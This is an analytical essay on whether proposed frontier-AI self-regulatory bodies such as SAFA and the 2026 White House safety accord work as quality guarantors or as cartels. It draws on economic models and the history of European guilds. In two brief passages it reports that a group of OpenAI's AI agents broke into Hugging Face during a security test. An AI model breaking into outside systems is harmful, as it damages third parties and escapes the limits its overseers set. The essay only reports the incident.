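# Industry Self-Regulatory Bodies for Frontier AI: Quality Guarantors or Cartels

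## What a self-regulatory body is, and what AI companies are building

In industry self-regulation, the companies in a trade write its rules, and sometimes inspect one another and punish offenders, either in place of a government agency or alongside one. The private body that does this is called a self-regulatory organization, or SRO. Craft guilds were a precursor. The best-known American example today is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices the firms that buy and sell securities for the public.

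In 2026 several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, began planning an SRO of their own. Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) hope to open it around the turn of the year, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Separately, six companies signed safety commitments at the White House on September 29 and have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Supporters see the start of a credible safety regime for a technology that Washington has been slow to regulate, though at least one competitor sees a cartel.

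### Five kinds of body

An SRO is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that writes rules for that industry and may enforce them. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, for example, and its staff write rules of conduct, examine the firms and bring cases against those that break the rules, with penalties up to expulsion. FINRA is a supervised SRO because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can approve, change or overturn its rules and decisions. An SRO can also be unsupervised, as SAFA would be under current plans.

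A trade association represents an industry. PhRMA, the American drug makers' association, lobbies Congress and publishes research and codes of conduct, but companies don't need its permission to sell drugs. A technical standards body writes specifications and mostly leaves it to others to use them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva publishes ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, but does not certify companies against it. Certifiers do that work, testing a product or a firm against a written standard and vouching for the result. UL, whose mark appears on toasters, is a certifier. A government regulator has legal authority. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market even if the manufacturer never agreed to its rules, and it answers to elected officials and the courts.

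Real organizations combine these roles. UL developed its laboratories while writing its own standards, and many trade associations also run certification schemes. An organization's name is therefore a poor guide to what it does. It is more useful to ask who writes the rules, who checks compliance, who can punish a breach, and whom the staff answer to.

### Assurance or restriction

Someone who uses an AI model cannot tell whether it would help a stranger build a pathogen, or whether it would break into a computer network while carrying out an ordinary task. The developer knows more, though not everything, and has reasons to sound reassuring. An expert body with access to models before release could close part of that gap by producing safety assurance, meaning evidence an outsider can rely on that a product meets a stated safety standard. On this hypothesis, an SRO guarantees a quality that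 customers and the public cannot check for themselves.

The rival hypothesis is that the body restricts competition in the name of safety. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output, prices, entry or rivalry for their own gain, and a committee of market leaders that decides who may release a product, and when, could act as one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made this charge against the dominant American labs on September 13, 2026. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but said the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, which is a reason to discount the charge slightly but not to dismiss it.

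An SRO can improve safety and protect large companies from competition at the same time, and so can a single rule. One of the 2026 proposals would require every developer to submit a new model for up to thirty days of outside testing before release. The testers may well catch a dangerous model, but the delay would hurt a small company with a single product and a few months of cash far more than it would hurt Google. Asking whether an SRO is "really" about safety therefore tends to be unproductive, since its founders may be sincere and still profit from the rules they write.

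### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry safety organization, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The FMF is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues and chambers of commerce.

The FMF's output is typical of a trade association with a serious research interest. It publishes briefs and technical reports on how developers test models for dangerous capabilities and how they decide what to do about the results. The founding companies and philanthropic donors put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 the members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats. None of this amounts to regulation, because a developer can ignore an FMF report without penalty and can release whatever it likes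 without joining.

The planners of SAFA want a stronger body than the FMF. The fullest public account of their thinking is 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which retells a report by the American technology publication The Information. According to the article, SAFA would be better able to see that standards are carried out, and could take part directly in testing.

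### From a July essay to SAFA

The idea entered public debate on July 14, 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body along the lines of FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how it would work. Companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and testers would check them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

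That last step matters more than the rest of the design because a body whose approval is required for deployment can keep a company's product off the market. A voluntary testing club can embarrass a company that stays away, but it cannot block the product. The power to block products makes a safety regime effective, but it also makes a cartel profitable. Hassabis also expected the money to "likely mostly come from industry," because testing on this scale needs expensive computing and scarce experts.

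Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop on the same FINRA template. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, one a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and another a former chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute, thought the template "could be a reasonable answer" to a real coordination problem. But they worried that nobody had said how the body would be funded, whether it would have guaranteed access to models or only as much as each lab chose to give, or what would happen when a test found something the government wanted to classify.

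The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. It is unclear whether the draft grew out of the Bessent proposal. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 writes that the process stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The two accounts are compatible, and both rely on the same report in The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government involved itself further.

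The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in discussions before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. At the time, researchers were resigning from the labs with warnings about catastrophe, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and code, during a security test. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed the joint work and said the idea came from Hassabis. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

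SAFA would reportedly have four jobs. It would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what the labs must do to honor their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to supplement its tests, but nobody has settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

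It is also unclear who would be included. SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so it would in effect decide which models count as frontier models. 李 reports that the planners do not expect the first round to cover Meta or the many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a new barrier to entry and that open-weight developers in particular would be excluded from writing the rules. A company left out of the first round avoids the early costs, but may later have to follow rules it did not help write.

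The working group's list of possible leaders reaches across party lines. For chief executive and chair it has considered:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

The candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit AI research group, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of whom the founders want than of who will run the organization. Christiano's two posts suggest that few people who know this work well are independent of both the labs and the government's own testers.

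Stan notes that the companies have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers, and without the power to fine or expel members, FINRA would be only a standards body. SAFA also lacks an equivalent of the SEC, which oversees FINRA. The labs adopted the FINRA model when they still wanted federal oversight, and they still use its name now that they have no federal supervisor. As of early December 2026, SAFA is apparently still a plan, with its launch window just opening. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that such a body would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public alarm by founding a new organization. That would be a third outcome, in which the body neither protects the public nor hurts a rival.

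### The September 2026 commitments

Five days after the SAFA story, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document at the White House. According to Semafor and Politico reporting recounted in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg, rather than SAFA's planners, conceived it after a talk with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He sent a draft around before the meeting, and Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition reportedly stalled the public-private regulator, were thus the main sponsors of the voluntary alternative.

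Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang signed for Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Chief executive Sundar Pichai signed for Google, and president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch and Microsoft had helped found the FMF three years earlier.

The document goes by two names. Stan gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as do several other outlets. Both names almost certainly refer to the same document, because the date, the signers and the four main points match.

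Its core is four "layers of controls and audits," which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. Each company undertakes to:

1. use "robust internal controls" to keep watch on what its models can do and on their alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers meant it to have), both in training and once the models are in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep the models from breaking into computer systems or getting into them in ways nobody intended;
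2. give a team inside the company the authority to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems;
3. bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing from outside;
4. have an independent committee of its board of directors receive reports from all of these people and see that the company deals with the issues they raise.

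The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and share best practices, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Over time, the accord states, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes this line and notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

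The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other," a remark that Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* before the White House released the text. Under the four layers, however, each company polices itself through its own controls, an internal team, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board. Only the regular meetings involve one company in another's conduct, and they are also the part most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

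In the third layer, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," but the company itself decides what they are intended to do. A developer with thin controls that work as designed could therefore pass, and could do better than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. To count as safety assurance, the audit would need a stated standard, common to all six companies or at least public, and the accord does not contain one.

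Two months later, on December 3, 2026, the White House published a schedule after the companies met the administration's AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

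The commitments have not created an SRO as defined above, because they have no staff and no common rulebook, and nobody can expel a member. They have created a sudden demand for AI safety auditors, but no industry body exists to say who is qualified to be one. SAFA reportedly plans to accredit auditors and define what voluntary promises require in practice, which would fill that gap. But even if SAFA opens on schedule, it will open at about the time the companies' deadline for hiring passes, so the first auditors will probably start work under terms that each company has negotiated for itself. Meta, whose chief executive drafted the accord, is not among SAFA's planners and has given no sign that it would accept SAFA's list of accredited auditors.

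## Why competitors might police quality, and why they might restrict supply

A company has a commercial reason to buy an outside audit when its product is better than customers can see. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed what happens when no seller can offer such proof, using the example of used cars with faults that only the seller knows about. This explains why competitors might want a common inspector. But the arrangement becomes a problem when the competitors also control how many products the inspector approves.

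### Hidden quality

Suppose an AI product comes in a safe and an unsafe version. Buyers value the safe one at 100 and the unsafe one at 20. The safe one costs 60 to make and the unsafe one 10. Of the products on offer, 40% are safe. If buyers could tell the two versions apart, both would sell, and the value to the buyer would exceed the production cost by 40 for each safe sale and 10 for each unsafe sale.

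Buyers who cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones will pay at most the average value, which is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. A safe product costs 60 to make, so the safe producers leave. Buyers then realize that everything still on sale is unsafe, and the price falls to 20 or less. For every hundred products, the market loses the gain of 1,600 from the 40 safe ones and keeps only the gain of 600 from the 60 unsafe ones.

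The problem can be worse when there are many grades of quality. Sellers of the best goods leave first, which lowers the average quality and drives out sellers of the next best. In Akerlof's version, no cars sell at any price, even though for every car there is a buyer who values it 50% more than its owner does.

A trusted certificate reverses this. Buyers will pay up to 100 for a certified product, so the safe producers return, and each would pay up to 40 for the certificate. The certifier doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it passes every safe product and, by mistake, a third of the unsafe ones. Sixty products are then certified, 40 of them safe, and a buyer would pay about 73 for one. Safe producers stay in business until the certifier passes two-thirds of the unsafe products. A certificate can therefore be accurate enough for the sellers even when many of the certified products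 are unsafe.

Akerlof listed other remedies, including guarantees, licensing and brand names, which give a disappointed customer someone to punish. He also noticed that such institutions tend to be large, so concentrations of power can develop, "with ill consequences of their own."

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies the theory to AI through a user study in a simulated market of reliable and unreliable AI systems, varying how much users could learn about each one. In the paper's model, full disclosure solves the problem because users then choose by true quality. That is plausible for accuracy, which a tester can measure and print on a label, but less plausible for the chance that an AI system will help a stranger build a pathogen, which is harder to measure and which the buyer may not care about.

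### A certifier that restricts supply

Now suppose the existing producers control the certificate, and buyers differ in how much they will pay for a certified product. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. The keenest buyer would pay almost 100, and the price must fall by 1 to sell each additional unit. Each unit still costs 60 to produce.

An open certifier passes anyone who meets the standard. Competition pushes the price down to 60, and 40 units sell. Buyers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and the price, which totals ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. Producers only cover their costs.

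A cartel would choose Q to maximize its profit, (P − 60) × Q = (40 − Q) × Q, which is largest at 20 units. The price is then 80, and the producers earn 400. Buyers gain only 200, for a total surplus of 600. The missing 200 is the surplus lost on 20 units that buyers valued above their production cost but nobody sold.

Without any certificate, safe products do not sell, and the surplus from them is zero. A restrictive certifier, which yields a surplus of 600, is therefore better than none but still worse than an open one, which yields 800. Likewise, a historical guild or SRO may have improved on what came before and still have been a cartel, and people may have been better off with it even if its members earned rents, meaning income above what competition would allow. The useful comparison is with an open certifier, but often none existed.

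The producers can restrict supply without announcing a quota. A certification fee of 20 per unit gives the same price and output as a quota, but the certifier collects the 400. Pointless paperwork that costs each producer 20 per unit has the same effect on price and output, but nobody collects the 400, and total surplus falls to 200. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, predicts that a monopoly certifier will set a higher standard and test fewer products to maximize its revenue. Where sellers choose what to disclose, the same model predicts simple pass/fail tests with a standard that is too low.

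A price above cost does not prove a cartel either, because the margin may be what gives producers a reason to maintain quality. Suppose a safe producer sells one unit a year, which costs 60 to make. If it secretly switched to the unsafe version, it would save 50 on the next sale and then lose its customers. At an interest rate of 10%, a margin of 5 a year forever is worth 50 today, so a price of 65 is just enough to keep the producer honest. A price of 60 is too low, because the producer would have no future profits to lose. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that industry associations may be important for sustaining quality, and notes that many in Europe can limit entry, set standards and punish members.

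On these numbers, an association could justify a margin of 5 but not the cartel's 20. An outsider, however, sees only that prices went up. *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (Evans and Guinnane, 2005) makes the same point about the professions. Incomes have risen when licensing was introduced, as one would expect whether licensing raised quality or created a monopoly.

### When a profession sets its own minimum

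Unlike a certificate, a license or any other compulsory minimum standard takes products without it off the market. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland asked when such a minimum helps, and what happens if the profession sets it.

The blog Healthcare Economist explains his model using doctors. Their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and patients can see only the average. Better doctors have better alternatives, so they need a higher price to stay in practice. With no minimum standard, the best leave. A modest minimum excludes the worst doctors and so raises the average and the price, which brings the best back. Past some point, raising the minimum further only shrinks the supply. Standards help most when buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price, and better quality is cheap to provide.

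The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Leland. A seller of quality q stays in the market if the price is at least q, and buyers will pay 1 + 1.5 × (average quality) − (share of all sellers in the market). The gains are scaled so that the total with no minimum is 100.

| Minimum quality | Sellers in the market | Price | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
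| None | 80% | 0.80 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.14 (best for society) | 86% | 1.00 | 57 | 57 | 115 |
| 0.40 (best for the licensed sellers) | 60% | 1.45 | 70 | 28 | 98 |

With no minimum standard, the top fifth of sellers stay out of the market. Excluding the bottom seventh is enough to bring them all back. Excluding more sellers attracts no one else, but those who remain still gain from scarcity, so a profession that sets its own standard raises it until it excludes 40% of sellers. The result is slightly worse than having no standard. In the previous example, the cartel's certificate was better than no certificate because the uncertified market for safe products had collapsed completely, whereas here the market without a standard had only shrunk.

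Leland concluded that a profession is likely to set its own standard too high. Healthcare Economist reports the result as too high or too low, and a standard can be too low because the profession ignores what buyers gain from better quality. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality is a general problem but found that a minimum standard may or may not help, so hidden quality alone does not justify licensing. Even Leland's finding that markets generally provide too little quality did not hold when Metzger assumed that suppliers' opportunity costs decrease.

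Certification would probably do better than licensing in Leland's model, because buyers who want a cheap, mediocre service can still get one. But that advantage depends on the mediocre service harming only the buyer.

### Shared reputation and free riding

Besides wanting a certificate for its own product, each producer has a reason to care about its competitors' products, since the public often judges an industry as a whole. Baniak and Grajzl give the example of an E. coli outbreak at a single American farm that caused a lasting fall in retail sales of bagged spinach from every producer. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, attributed such group judgments to imperfect information. Outsiders observe each member's record imperfectly, so they also use the group's record to judge that member.

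The best measurement comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary program of safety and public outreach that began in earnest around 1990. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King followed the share prices of 735 companies after 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company took about 0.3% off the share price of others in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, it took off about 1.1%. After the program began, the effect was negligible, and they found no sign that memories of Bhopal had simply faded.

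So the shared reputation was real and the program protected it, but it is less clear whether the program made anyone safer. Barnett and King cite earlier studies in which members did not reduce pollution any faster than non-members, and Responsible Care had no outside auditors to check compliance. Investors were most likely calmer because of openness, including plant tours and quick, coordinated information after an accident. An AI industry body could reassure investors in the same way with good incident reports and a competent press office.

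Shared reputation also invites free riding, where a company benefits from others' precautions without paying for its own. Suppose a precaution costs one of six companies 10 and prevents a loss of trust worth 30 to the group, shared equally. The company that pays gets back only 5, so it does nothing. If all six took the precaution, each would spend 10 and get back 30. *Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2015) found that a shared brand can encourage companies too small to build a reputation alone to invest, or it can tempt them to rely on the group's reputation instead.

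A body with the power to inspect and punish could solve the problem. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) found that companies have more reason to form one when there are few members and monitoring is cheap. Frontier AI has few companies, but monitoring them is not cheap. Such a body also has its own reputation to protect. In the model in *Can self regulation work?* (Nunez, 2007), it exposes a member's fraud only if doing so improves its standing with consumers. If consumers would conclude that it had failed to watch its members, it conceals the fraud. Even when exposure would improve its standing, the member may be able to bribe it to stay silent.

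Nineteenth-century German credit cooperatives argued for decades about how many companies a self-regulatory body should cover. Evans and Guinnane describe how Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch's mostly urban cooperatives complained that failures among Friedrich Raiffeisen's rural ones would damage their name, and campaigned for compulsory audits. An 1889 law required an audit every two years, usually by a private auditing association, but each group kept complaining that the other's standards were too low.

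In Evans and Guinnane's model, if customers can tell two groups of producers apart and the groups' costs of providing quality are unrelated, customers learn nothing about one group from the other's failures. A common regulator can create a common reputation only if the groups are fairly similar and the cost of each extra unit falls as output grows. AI developers may well meet the cost condition. It is more doubtful that they are similar enough, because a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor users and cut them off, while the maker of an open-weight model cannot. If the public understands that difference, protecting the first company's reputation is a poor reason to regulate the second, though there may be better reasons.

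### Heading off legislation

Companies can also regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models consumers who can get a law passed, but only through costly organizing and lobbying. An industry can prevent the law by voluntarily regulating itself enough that consumers no longer find lobbying worthwhile.

For example, suppose a law would give the public protection worth 100 and winning it would cost 30. A voluntary program worth 71 is then slightly better for the public than fighting for the law. If it is also cheaper for the companies, everybody gains, although the public gets less protection than the law would have provided. If winning the law would cost 90, the threat of it is weaker, and the industry only has to offer a program worth 11.

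Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater. This is better evidence of an effect on harm than the Responsible Care study provides. But the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* suggest that companies can fend off a law without doing much. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules.

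The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Companies that want to prevent legislation therefore have a reason to include their rivals, even if they would otherwise want to exclude them. The White House commitments of September 2026, which Meta and xAI signed, fit this motive better than SAFA does.

### Raising rivals' costs

An industry, or at least its largest members, may instead welcome regulation. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave the standard account of how a company can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. This is safer than predatory pricing, the older worry, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a rival and hopes to recover the money later. A rival with higher costs cuts output and raises prices immediately, whether or not it leaves the market, and the company that raised those costs doesn't need cash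 reserves to cover losses.

A company can profit from a safety rule even if the rule raises its own costs. In the earlier example, every producer's cost is 60, the price is 60 and nobody earns a profit. A new safety rule adds 5 per unit to the costs of the largest company, which already has a testing department, and 20 to everyone else's. The others can no longer sell below 80 without losing money. The largest company, with costs of 65, sells 20 units at just under 80 and earns about 300. Buyers' gains fall from 800 to 200, so the overall loss is about 300 after counting the company's profit. The rule is still worth having if it prevents more than that in harm from accidents, but the company would support it either way.

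*Exclusion and Antitrust* describes an allegation that in 1914 the aluminum maker Alcoa paid electric utilities not to supply power to its rivals, which would have had no purpose except to exclude them. Decades later, Alcoa testified in favor of mandatory climate legislation. In explaining why, the president of its energy division said it was particularly important that the law give credit for past progress, according to *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. Alcoa had itself cut greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% since 1990. The cut benefited the public, and a law that gave credit for it would also have benefited Alcoa. A frontier developer that already tests its models extensively and wants those tests made compulsory is in much the same position.

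### When the harm falls on third parties

Every argument so far that competitors will police quality has relied on a customer, investor or legislator who can hurt the company. Customers are the most dependable, but they pay for safety only when they are at risk themselves. A factory that pollutes a river does not pay for the fish that die downstream, and Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that profit-seeking companies are unlikely to regulate themselves under such conditions.

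A certificate does not help when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Suppose that two AI models serve the customer equally well and are worth 100 to each buyer. The careful one costs 60 to supply. The careless one costs 10 but causes expected harm of 80 to strangers. Including that harm, the careful model creates a surplus of 40 and the careless one a surplus of 10. But even if both are perfectly labeled, the buyer will not pay extra for the careful model, and the careless developer can undercut it by 50.

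Liability can correct this. If the careless developer has to pay for the harm, its cost rises to 90 and the careful model wins. But if victims can prove their case only half the time, its expected cost is 50 and the careless model wins again. This difficulty of proof is a serious weakness for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that, without significant changes to the law, courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because it is hard to show which agent caused what. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Even if courts worked perfectly, a developer worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of it.

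This does not describe everyday AI failures very well, because much of the harm falls on paying customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules raise investment, though strict ones cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

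Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which are much more like the polluted river. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have been customers of the company whose model helped make it. The comparison is not exact, because developers and their families would be in danger too, which gives them a real reason to be careful. But each company considers only its own share of the danger, and may think that holding back would only give the market to a less careful rival.

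Another problem with relying on reputation to prevent catastrophes is that the pressure comes after the event. Smaller incidents can create some of that pressure earlier. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed an outsider, and the public alarm that followed was part of the background to SAFA. But such incidents may not happen in time, or may not resemble the catastrophe.

That makes the threat of regulation very important. The White House told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first, which left federal rules possible. The more seriously SAFA's members take that possibility, the more demanding its standards will probably be.

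## How guilds controlled entry and protected their privileges

From the twelfth or thirteenth century until 1800 or later, anyone who wanted to bake bread or weave cloth for sale in most European towns needed a guild's permission. A guild was an association of masters in one trade who held a legal privilege to practice it in a given place. The masters decided who could compete with them. Economic historians still disagree about how much harm guilds did.

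The largest body of evidence comes from one of the guilds' harshest critics, the Oxford economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie. *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (Ogilvie, 2020) draws on 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies, covering more than 400 occupations between the late tenth and late nineteenth centuries. The sample behind each average matters more than this total, and it ranges from a few dozen guilds to more than a thousand. Guilds that fought over money and membership also probably left more records than guilds that did not.

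### From apprentice to master

A guild's power usually started with a charter from the town or the ruler. A weavers' guild, for example, might hold the sole right to weave certain fabrics, sell them, buy the wool and yarn, and hire the spinners within the town and sometimes the surrounding district. Ogilvie notes in *The Economics of Guilds* that guilds also enforced "well-known" rights that no charter mentioned, which led to constant disputes with neighboring trades.

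Nobody could practice the trade independently without joining the guild. In most craft guilds, a boy first served several years as an apprentice, for little or no pay. He then worked for daily wages as a journeyman, often moving from town to town, and might have to make a "masterpiece" to show his skill. Only masters could run a workshop. They employed everyone else, so a guild was closer to an employers' association than to a labor union.

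An applicant usually also had to be a citizen of the town, and fewer than 39% of urban householders were. In Montbéliard, citizenship cost more than a year of a journeyman's wages in 1603 and eight years' wages in 1748. The guild then charged its own fee, which averaged 276 days of a laborer's wages, more than a year's earnings, across 1,102 guilds in seven societies. Masterpieces, feasts, gifts and bribes cost extra, and in seventeenth-century Paris they came to 750 days' wages for a journeyman grocer.

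The average fee of 276 days' wages comes to about 20 days' wages a year when spread over a 25-year career at 5% interest. A young man with savings or a willing lender could manage that, so the fee would have excluded most of the poor but not every outsider. In a sample of 245 guilds, masters' sons paid 43% of what other local applicants paid. Some guilds also capped their numbers. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, guilds allowed at most 20 metal engravers and 72 clockmakers.

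Guilds also restricted members who wanted to expand their businesses. Many limited each master to one workshop, a set number of workers and an output quota. One German guild forbade masters to offer their workers hot drinks in the evening, because other masters would then have had to do the same.

Ogilvie estimates that a successful guild could hold output to between 33% and 67% of what was technically feasible, and that guild prices averaged 47% above competitive ones. The hypothetical cartel in the previous section halved output and raised the price by a third, so on these figures real guilds did comparable damage. But the price estimate relies on the few places where records allow a comparison, and these may not have been typical. One is fourteenth-century London, where guild fishmongers charged 54% more than competitors outside the guild, though part of that gap could reflect higher-quality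 fish.

### Whom the guilds kept out

Besides financial barriers, guilds restricted entry by sex, religion, ancestry and skin color. Well under 1% of guilds admitted women as masters. A master's widow could often keep his workshop open, but usually under conditions, such as not remarrying. Ogilvie, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, counts 55 all-female guilds over some six centuries, compared with tens of thousands of male ones. Virtually all guilds excluded Jews. Some German guilds demanded proof of eight legitimately born great-grandparents, and some Spanish guilds rejected boys whose skin was darker than quince jam.

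Migrants had to win over the existing masters as well as buy citizenship. In 1553 the journeyman Wolfgang Vincentz extended his travels a second time because he did not know which masters in Breslau would oppose him.

Prejudice was common outside the guilds too, so their rules may not explain all of this exclusion. Ogilvie replies that the rules would have been unnecessary if everyone had shared the prejudice. Many masters wanted to hire women and Jews, and many customers wanted to buy from them. When France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of women and men applied to practice trades that guilds had controlled. In Sweden, however, Arnfred (2026) studied women who owned workshops in four towns after laws of 1847 and 1864 opened the trades, and found that the laws did not have the intended effect. More women found work as artisans' employees, but other barriers to ownership remained.

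Across 47 towns in nine countries, guild masters made up 36% of household heads and 8% of inhabitants. Ogilvie is right that they were a privileged minority, although 36% is a large one. Individual guilds were much smaller. In 1784 the German town of Fulda had 8,500 people and 21 guilds, which averaged 13 members each. Thirteen neighbors can watch one another closely, which helps them maintain either quality or prices.

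### The bargain with rulers

A guild could discipline its own members, but it needed a court to act against outsiders. In 1742 a town court jailed a villager's wife for selling nails from elsewhere, after the local nailsmith complained. Courts also enforced guild rules against members. In 1669 one fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's annual wage for letting a female servant weave. Courts could punish customers too, as in 1662, when one in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

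Rulers expected something in return for guild privileges. In 732 observations from 16 European economies, guilds offered them cash, regular taxes, cheap loans, help with tax collection, military contributions and political support. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings on lobbying and external conflicts every year between 1598 and 1760. If it had fifty members, each contributed a little over two days' earnings a year, a small expense for a protected market. Average lobbying spending among 43 guilds was far higher, at 1,759 days' earnings a year, though guilds that spent heavily on politics may have been more likely to keep accounts of it.

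The finance minister Turgot, who tried and failed to abolish the French guilds in 1776, wrote to the king that they had supporters at court because guild conflicts were among the "most abundant sources of profits for the people of the Palace."

A powerful customer could get a guild's privileges suspended. The butchers of 's-Hertogenbosch, in the Dutch Republic, owned the stalls in the town's meat hall, whose number was fixed, and enrolled their heirs as toddlers. In 1770 the commander of the local garrison complained that his soldiers were paying too much for meat, and the authorities let in outside sellers. Three years later the guild protested that the newcomers were cheaper only because their meat was bad. It regained its privileges on condition that it restrain its prices. *Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2020) presents this as an extreme case of a closed guild. The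 butchers' defense is the standard one for any producers' monopoly, and it is hard to check when buyers cannot judge quality.

SAFA would start without this kind of privilege, since no court would punish a developer for lacking its approval. Hassabis's plan to make testing a condition of deployment would be much closer to a guild charter.

### How much power guilds had in practice

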